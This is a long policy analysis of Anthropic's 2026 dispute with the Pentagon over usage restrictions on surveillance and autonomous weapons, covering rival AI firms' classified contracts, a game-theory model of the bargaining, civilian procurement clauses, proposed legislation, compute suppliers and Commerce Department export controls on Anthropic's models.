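Anthropic made its largest concession while bargaining with the Pentagon over a future sale, before anyone had threatened it with a designation. During the GenAI.mil talks, it agreed to drop all but two of its usage restrictions and showed some flexibility about how those two would work.

The February 24 ultimatum did not visibly change Anthropic's position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused it two days later. After Hegseth's post, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" from the department would change its position on either issue.

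Anthropic's earlier concessions don't show that polite bargaining works better than threats, because companies usually give up what they care about least first. By February only the hardest points were left. Anthropic's chief science officer told the court that dropping the remaining limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Yielding would also have carried risks. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, and the company told investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to think it was not living up to its values. Anthropic depends on a few thousand skilled people, so this might easily have done more harm than losing an agreement worth 0.5 percent of revenue. The threat to its commercial customers was much more serious, and Anthropic chose to fight it in court.

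Anthropic was more conciliatory after the designation, though this did not amount to a retreat. It offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost during the transition, going further than Amodei's earlier promise of a smooth handover. Amodei also kept negotiating with Michael, but Michael's March 4 email saying they were "very close" does not show what either side had given up.

The later talks about Mythos concerned defensive cybersecurity, a use Anthropic had never refused. The American Bazaar reported, citing Reuters, that the company had also talked with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about protecting infrastructure. A US official said that meetings between Anthropic's staff and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped the administration develop an executive order on AI. Anthropic may have hoped this cooperation would improve relations. There is no public sign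 that it offered to drop either restriction in return, and it was still fighting the designation in court in the autumn.

### The February change to Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's release of a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, complicates this account. The policy contains the company's own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Since 2023 it had committed Anthropic to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version replaced that unconditional promise with one to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of the company's models.

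Anthropic said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company would struggle to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors kept advancing.

Despite the timing, the available evidence suggests that Anthropic did not change the policy because of pressure from the Pentagon. CNN cited a person familiar with the matter who said the two were unrelated. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the court record supports the same conclusion. The district court described three months of negotiations in detail, and all of the disagreement was about how the military could use Claude. Hegseth had not asked Anthropic to train models faster or to promise never to pause, so the change gave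 him nothing he had demanded.

Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as a reason for no longer promising to pause training alone. That was a complaint about the government's failure to act on the whole industry, which is different from giving in to a threat over a contract. On the public evidence, the revision should not count as a concession to the Pentagon, though it did weaken Anthropic's earlier promise to pause training.

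### What replacing Claude cost the government

The break also cost the government money, much of it in staff time, though there is no public estimate of the total. On March 2, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had apparently begun shutting off Claude before it knew which of its work relied on Claude.

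The Pentagon had more to replace. The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*, a summary of news reports, says the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June. The October announcement that it had stopped using Claude suggests the last third took about as long to move as the first two. That last third probably included classified systems, where each replacement model needs its own approval and testing.

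During the seven months it took to remove Claude, the Pentagon still needed Anthropic's engineers in case something went wrong. Trump threatened to punish the company if it was unhelpful, which suggests that officials knew this. Anthropic's offer of continued support made the transition easier.

The pressure also affected contractors that had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon or had used it to write the products' software. The Industry Trade Associations said their members would need to re-engineer these products to keep their contracts, and did not know what the rules required when Claude had only helped to create something. They also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. The associations were arguing for Anthropic and had an interest in making the consequences sound serious. Still, a company that fears being blacklisted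 over a contract dispute has good reason to charge the government more or to keep its best products for other customers.

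## Did other AI companies accept the terms that Anthropic refused?

Most of them did. By May 1, 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI negotiated limits that partly resemble Anthropic's, Google settled for weaker ones, and the terms of the other six remain largely secret. These deals made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude.

### How a willing rival changes the bargain

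A government that depends on one supplier hurts itself by cutting that supplier off. But if a second company will do the same work on the government's terms, the government loses little and the second company gains the business. Each developer therefore has a reason to accept a term that both dislike.

A simple game illustrates this. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to accept an "any lawful use" term. The numbers are invented and rest on these assumptions:

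- The developers have equally good models and choose at the same time, without consulting each other.
- The government's business is worth 6 in total. They split it if they make the same choice. Otherwise the one that accepts gets all of it.
- Accepting costs a developer 2, through angry staff, a damaged reputation and its own objections to the term.
- If only one developer refuses, the government punishes it, at a cost to that developer of 3. If both refuse, the government still needs a model, so it buys on their terms and punishes nobody.

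| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each developer does better by accepting, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refuses, and 1 instead of −3 if the rival accepts. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by refusing together.

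If the developers disliked the term more, so that accepting it lowered each one's payoff by 4, each would make whichever choice it expected its rival to make. A developer would refuse alone only if accepting lowered its payoff by more than 6, or by more than 3 if there were no punishment. Anthropic behaved like a company that disliked the term very strongly.

The real dispute differed from the game in important ways. The Pentagon's substitutes were not ready in February, which is partly why removing Claude took seven months. Refusing also brought a reward that the table leaves out. Users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal, which helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). As in the game, the developers negotiated separately. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that OpenAI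 thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic. The same problem arises when companies want to slow AI development together.

People on both sides seem to have understood these incentives. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". In a July letter asking Hegseth to provide the contracts, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

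### The agreements of 2026

xAI was first. Warren's letter cites an Axios report of February 23 on its deal to use Grok in classified systems. Hegseth met Amodei the next day, so he already had another frontier developer willing to do classified work. OpenAI began negotiating on February 25 and signed on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Google followed in late April.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies and added Oracle later that day. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 is for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

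| Company | Date of classified agreement | Public wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported February 23 | None by July |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| Google | Late April | Neither use intended "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
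| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Announced May 1 | None by July |

The Pentagon had fewer options than the list suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly for their cloud services, and Nvidia for its chips. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The realistic replacements for Claude were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three suppliers were still enough for the Pentagon to play them off against each other, and it said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one company.

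### Did OpenAI get the limits that Anthropic wanted?

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and argued that the contract protected these limits better than Anthropic's earlier agreement had. OpenAI also said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

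Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where they were legal, while OpenAI allowed "all lawful purposes" and defined its limits mostly by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy.

This matters most for weapons. Under the contract, OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies that existed when it was signed. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions disagreed with that claim, though he thought it was stronger for the weapons directive than for the surveillance laws. Even if the directive were locked in, it would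 allow some weapons that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

On surveillance, the first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again by citing existing law. That left room for the AI analysis of purchased records that worried Amodei. Staff and customers objected, Altman admitted the deal had been rushed, and OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. Under the new text, which specifically mentions commercially acquired personal data, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

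The amendment's text gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, but lawyers disagree about how much it would restrain the Pentagon in practice. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the word "intentionally" could leave a large loophole. If an analyst gave the model a broader task and it produced information about particular Americans along the way, the Pentagon could call the result incidental.

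Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a determined government lawyer might get around the rest. Intelligence lawyers use "surveillance" in a narrow legal sense that covers intercepting communications, so they could argue that analyzing purchased location data is not surveillance. They could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, so an agency could still run a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque. The first argument is weak because the amendment explicitly mentions purchased data, and that phrase would otherwise have almost no effect, but the second is harder to answer. Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because current law lets agencies analyze such data.

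OpenAI relied on technology as well as contract wording. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controlled and could update, and with its own security-cleared staff involved. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device itself. Anthropic reportedly thought this made little difference, because the models would run in the cloud anyway. Tillipman thinks the safety software could be the strongest protection, because it could block a forbidden use as it happened, while a contract claim might take months or years to resolve.

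It is unclear what happens if that software blocks a lawful request. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also told them they did not get to make operational decisions.

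If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI has more control over a working military system than Anthropic had over Claude, which Anthropic could not monitor or switch off after delivery. Yet the Pentagon treated Anthropic as the company that might disable its model during a war. Technical control therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a supplier claiming the right to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

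The Pentagon's negotiating position is also puzzling. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that late in its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon was willing to compromise on other points but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party data about Americans. Within days it had agreed to restrict that kind of analysis in OpenAI's contract. Either the Pentagon thinks the new clause permits more than OpenAI thinks it does, or it was willing to give OpenAI something it would not give Anthropic. Warren asked Hegseth whether other companies had received offers that Anthropic had not.

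#### A disputed contract document

Documents released in September added to the doubts about OpenAI's contract. *The Intercept*, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the pages covered the 2025 agreements with all four developers but included a classified-network contract only for OpenAI.

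One document described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a separate document showed that OpenAI had agreed on February 6 to a contract version with the same number. OpenAI said the released text was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this. The February 27 agreement contains a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

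OpenAI may be right that the final contract does not contain the phrase, but it also says the Pentagon asked for it. A model trained to refuse very little would make permissive contract terms more useful to the military.

### Google's weaker terms

Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on a report by The Information. The agreement says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight and control. It also gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

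Lawyers generally read "should not" as advice rather than a prohibition. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that Google's deal lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have. He also reads the deal as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its promises.

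Google did withdraw in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. There is no sign that the Pentagon punished Google. Withdrawing left the government free to hire someone else, unlike a usage restriction, which limits what it can do with a product it has already bought.

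### Project Maven and the power of employees

Google faced a similar choice in 2018, when it was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to identify objects in drone footage for Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

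Google lost little by giving up Maven after its employees protested. The contract was worth a few million dollars, and the Pentagon did not threaten the rest of Google's business. The protest also did not stop the work, which Palantir took over. People still often cite Maven as proof that employees can change a company's military policy, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) uses it to illustrate how staff and managers can clash over defense contracts.

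In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google would not be able to see how the Pentagon used its models on isolated military networks. Google confirmed the deal the next day. The letter later drew about 1,000 signatures, but the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful".

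In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees explain why the second protest failed. Layoffs had made workers more cautious, and companies hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder. Some employees did not know about the deal because managers had not clearly announced it. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that refusing might bring serious legal and business risks. The government's treatment of Anthropic made the argument about risk much more convincing than it would have been in 2018.

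Employees had more success at OpenAI. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned, and OpenAI amended its contract within three days of signing it. Customers were leaving at the same time, so the employees' influence is hard to isolate. Neither group persuaded OpenAI to cancel the deal. Employees of both companies also filed court briefs supporting Anthropic, which won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit.

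In the payoff table, employees lower a company's payoff from accepting the terms, while the government lowers its payoff from refusing. A protest at a single company has to outweigh both the lost business and the punishment. Protests at several companies at once could do more, because each developer would have better reason to expect its rivals to refuse too. The joint letter was a step toward coordinated protest, but xAI had already signed, and the Pentagon needed only one or two willing suppliers.

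### The attempt to extend the terms to civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. Its contracting officers would have to include the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), whenever they bought AI. The draft gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, it would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the developer's own policies. That prohibition would have affected how developers train their models.

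In June, GSA revised its clause to drop the sweeping license and focus on protecting government data in large language models, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft also protected contractors' trade secrets and gave them a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause.

GSA issued its clause around October 1 as a "deviation", which let it change its contracts before completing a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 and included some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

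Later that month GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies would get 40 percent off Claude usage, with no minimum purchase. The civilian government was therefore seeking more business with Anthropic only weeks after the Pentagon had finished removing the company's products. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had not led to a lasting, government-wide rule that developers must give up their restrictions.

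### What Congress might change

Congress could settle part of the argument by passing new legal limits on military AI, which would apply under every "any lawful use" contract without renegotiation.

The most advanced proposal is in the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and explain what it requires. People would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down. The military would have to test the weapons under realistic conditions and record how they chose targets. The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

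The committee largely supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text does not ban them. The text would provide some of the oversight that Amodei said was missing, but it offers less specific protection against domestic surveillance than several competing Democratic proposals. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced separate bills on military AI, and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning its use in nuclear targeting. The committee included much of Kelly's bill but not Gillibrand's ban.

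By October 15, the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, Allison McManus was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Center for American Progress).

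### Should a contract settle these questions?

The argument for the Pentagon's terms is based on democratic control of the military. Voters elect the President and Congress, but not the executives of AI companies. If suppliers could forbid lawful operations, they would be making military policy, possibly for commercial or ideological reasons. Another company might use the same power to block operations that Anthropic's supporters consider essential.

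Some critics of military AI share this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told *The Intercept* that private companies were gaining power over wartime decisions that should be the state's responsibility. She was also alarmed that the Pentagon wanted models with fewer safeguards, so she would presumably favor stricter public rules over an "any lawful use" term.

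The democratic argument is strongest when the law already contains a considered answer. It is weaker for AI surveillance of purchased data, because Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before anyone could combine so many records so easily. In such cases, an "any lawful use" term leaves the decision to the executive branch, which is also the first to interpret the law. Secrecy weakens the argument further, because lawmakers cannot easily supervise terms they have not seen. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of its new agreements.

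When a company declines to sell its product for one purpose, the government can still buy from a competitor. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent any lawful operation for long. Anthropic had much more influence while Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks. That is a good reason for the military to keep several suppliers, but not a good reason to punish one for refusing.

Tillipman objects to both sides' reliance on contracts, which she calls "regulation by contract." She argues that procurement rules were never meant to decide how the military may use surveillance or lethal force. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI rewrote an important surveillance term over a weekend, and the public learned of the change from the chief executive's social media posts.

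Contracts are also hard to enforce against a government. Under ordinary procurement law, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI signed "other transaction agreements," which the usual disputes statute does not cover, so each company has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to cancel, but only after the forbidden use has happened. If the model reaches the military through Palantir or another contractor, a separate agreement may control what the developer can do.

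These problems apply to Anthropic's restrictions as well as OpenAI's. A future chief executive could drop the restrictions, and they never applied to Gemini or Grok. A law passed by Congress could cover every model the Pentagon uses, including any it builds itself, and the limits would not depend on which developer most needed the sale.

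## Can a government cut off a developer's cloud and chips without seizing anything?

Even a developer that sells nothing to the government has to buy computing power, and most companies that sell it are also military suppliers. Hegseth's February 27 ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, taken literally, would have cut off nearly all the company's compute. The big cloud companies kept serving Anthropic, and within weeks two of them had signed much larger deals with it. In June the government found a quicker way to hurt the company, an export order that didn't require suppliers' help.

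### Who supplies the compute

Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, in its own data centers. xAI, now part of SpaceX, also runs its own data centers but fills them with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX, so it depends on companies that compete with it.

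Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in 2026. The first four also share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A frontier developer would struggle to find enough compute in the United States without dealing with a defense contractor.

Anthropic said in its stock offering documents that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company amended the filing a week later, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its new total compute commitments at $895.4 billion. The table combines figures for the three big clouds from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026)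 with the SpaceX terms described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Signed | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | March 2026 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2026 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
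| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2025 | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May to October 2026 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

A government that wanted to cut Anthropic off would care more about when the suppliers can end their contracts than about when Anthropic can. SpaceX has the same 90-day right as Anthropic. When the other suppliers can leave may depend on whether a government order would excuse them from delivering, but Anthropic did not publish all the terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out.

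Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and promised up to $20 billion more. Amazon also bought about $5 billion in April and promised up to $15 billion more. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes that Anthropic repays later.

Officials could not easily use these investors to change Anthropic's policies from within. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold shares without ordinary voting rights. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust elects most of the board. An investor could still refuse to provide more money. Google can defer some of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so a boycott that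 drove away customers could also reduce the company's funding.

### If every contractor had obeyed the ban

Most of the contracts in the table did not exist on February 27. But Anthropic was already training and running Claude mainly on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and it had no large data centers of its own. The next table gives estimates of what would have happened if every military supplier had stopped dealing with the company that evening.

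| Relationship | Position on February 27 | How soon the loss would have hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google clouds | Supplied most of the compute for Claude | Within hours or days |
| Microsoft | Sold Claude to its customers; Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud capacity | Within days for sales; months or longer for capacity |
| Nvidia | Made some of the chips Anthropic rented; had promised to invest up to $10 billion | Months, since installed chips keep working |
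| Other investors with military business | Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier | A year or more |

The investment figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the timings are rough judgments. Losing its cloud providers would have mattered far more to Anthropic than anything else. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. At that rate, the $30 billion round alone could have paid for more than a year of compute, but the money would have been little use if the companies with capacity refused to sell.

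Anthropic could probably have survived the loss of one cloud provider. It has spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. It could have prioritized its most important customers and postponed some training while it looked for replacements. If it had lost Amazon and Google together, it would have had few other places to run its work.

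Suppliers without military business could not have filled the gap in time. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the blogger capefearadvisors, lists a 20-year lease at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a data-center company. The site is large, at about 401 megawatts, but TeraWulf won't deliver the capacity until 2027 and 2028. Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment for data centers run by its own partners, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, it started making those commitments around the end of September 2026, seven months after the ban.

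The ban also conflicted with Hegseth's wish to keep Claude serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Some of that service ran on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon could not have hosted it without doing business with Anthropic. A complete boycott would have cut off soldiers using Claude in the war with Iran.

A government might have accepted that drawback if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. But without compute the company could not have trained better models, which would have been a further problem if the government wanted it to keep developing them.

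### What the suppliers did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited for the narrower formal designation without announcing that they were leaving, then told customers that Claude would remain available outside Pentagon work.

In a statement carried by KQ2, a local television station, Microsoft said its lawyers had "studied the designation" and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon through products including its office software, its programming site GitHub, and its AI Foundry platform. A Google spokesperson said the company understood that the designation did not stop it from working with Anthropic on nondefense projects, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon said the same about its cloud customers.

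These statements limited the damage because they showed thousands of smaller companies how three of the country's best-advised contractors read the rule. Other advice to those companies had been more cautious. Several law firms had sent clients alerts about the possible reach of the government's actions, suggesting that contractors might do best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

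On March 10, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. It argued that the designation imposed "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" on companies that build products on Anthropic's models, GeekWire reported. Microsoft is one of those companies, so it was defending its own business as well as a partner's.

Nvidia does not appear to have made a similar public promise about supplying Anthropic. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, wrote to Hegseth in early March to object to using such a designation in a procurement dispute. The same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's investment in Anthropic would probably be its last there, but he gave Anthropic's expected stock offering as the reason. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia withheld chips.

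Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense company, said by contrast that it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look for other models, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model.

Lockheed gets most of its revenue from the US government and could replace Claude cheaply. By leaving Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have lost a huge customer and, in some cases, endangered an investment. Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth $30 billion, more than three times the ceiling of the Pentagon cloud contract that Microsoft shares with three rivals. This comparison understates the military's importance to the cloud companies, which have other defense and intelligence contracts, but Anthropic has since become more valuable to them. Sean calculates that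 the minimum payments in Anthropic's current agreements average about $34 billion a year across the three companies.

The Pentagon would also have struggled to punish all three cloud companies, because it runs much of its own work on their clouds. GenAI.mil, for example, began on Google's cloud. Dropping three of its four main cloud suppliers to isolate one AI company would have seriously harmed the military. A threat against a single cloud company would be more credible, because the others could take over its work, just as OpenAI could replace Anthropic.

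The suppliers' later deals are better evidence than their statements. Google signed its new hosting agreement in March, the month of the designation. Broadcom's financing took effect on March 31, five days after the court blocked the ban, and Amazon's agreement followed in April. In May, SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic just after joining the Pentagon's list of classified suppliers. The injunction probably made some of these decisions easier, so the deals don't show what the companies would have done if Hegseth had won in court.

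### Export licenses

The Commerce Department decides which chips American companies may sell abroad. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. In December he offered to allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 percent share.

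This is the clearest American case of officials using control over AI hardware to get something from a company. Congress had not passed a law setting the price, and many lawyers doubted the arrangement was legal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia had little reason to sue, since winning would not have forced the department to approve its next application.

Chip export licenses give the government more direct influence over a developer expanding abroad than over one whose data centers are in the United States. OpenAI, for example, needs American permission for the advanced chips in its planned data center in the United Arab Emirates. Officials can delay a license for an overseas site and cite the risk of chips reaching China. Because that risk is real, a political motive would be difficult to prove.

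In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos or Fable models. Checking every user's nationality would have been difficult, and on June 12, the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

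The department moved quickly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The June order also needed only one company's compliance, whereas Hegseth's ban depended on hundreds of contractors choosing to obey.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for its foreign employees and a list of approved organizations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards" and on how it released the models under the order. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls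 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

The government therefore obtained a commitment about these models while it was still restricting who could use them. The commitment's value is unclear because the letter gave no details and Anthropic had already been voluntarily briefing officials on its models. The government justified the order on national security grounds, so the commitment may have been meant to settle a safety concern and not been part of any wider bargaining. But other developers could see that the government might take their best product off the market with a single letter. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

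Fortune also reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and investors, triggered the order. If so, a supplier can give the government information as well as a way to apply pressure. Anthropic had warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "gain insight" into its business, though it was worried about their competing products.

### Land, power, permits and public computers

Governments can also influence where developers build. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. Developers would, among other conditions, have to help assess the national security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked the order that July, before it had led to any such data center, and issued his own to speed up permits. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for possible AI projects, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

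Biden's order shows how a government could exchange land for access to a developer's models. But a developer that disliked the conditions could build on private land, as most do. State and local authorities issue many of the permits for those projects, and utilities or grid operators usually decide when a data center can connect to the grid, which limits a president's control.

One exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that provides power to the Memphis area, where SpaceX has large data centers. Its board, whose members the President nominates, has to approve very large new customers. Officials could in principle delay power for one company and blame a shortage of generating capacity. There is no well-known American case of federal officials withholding land, power or a permit to make an AI developer change its policies.

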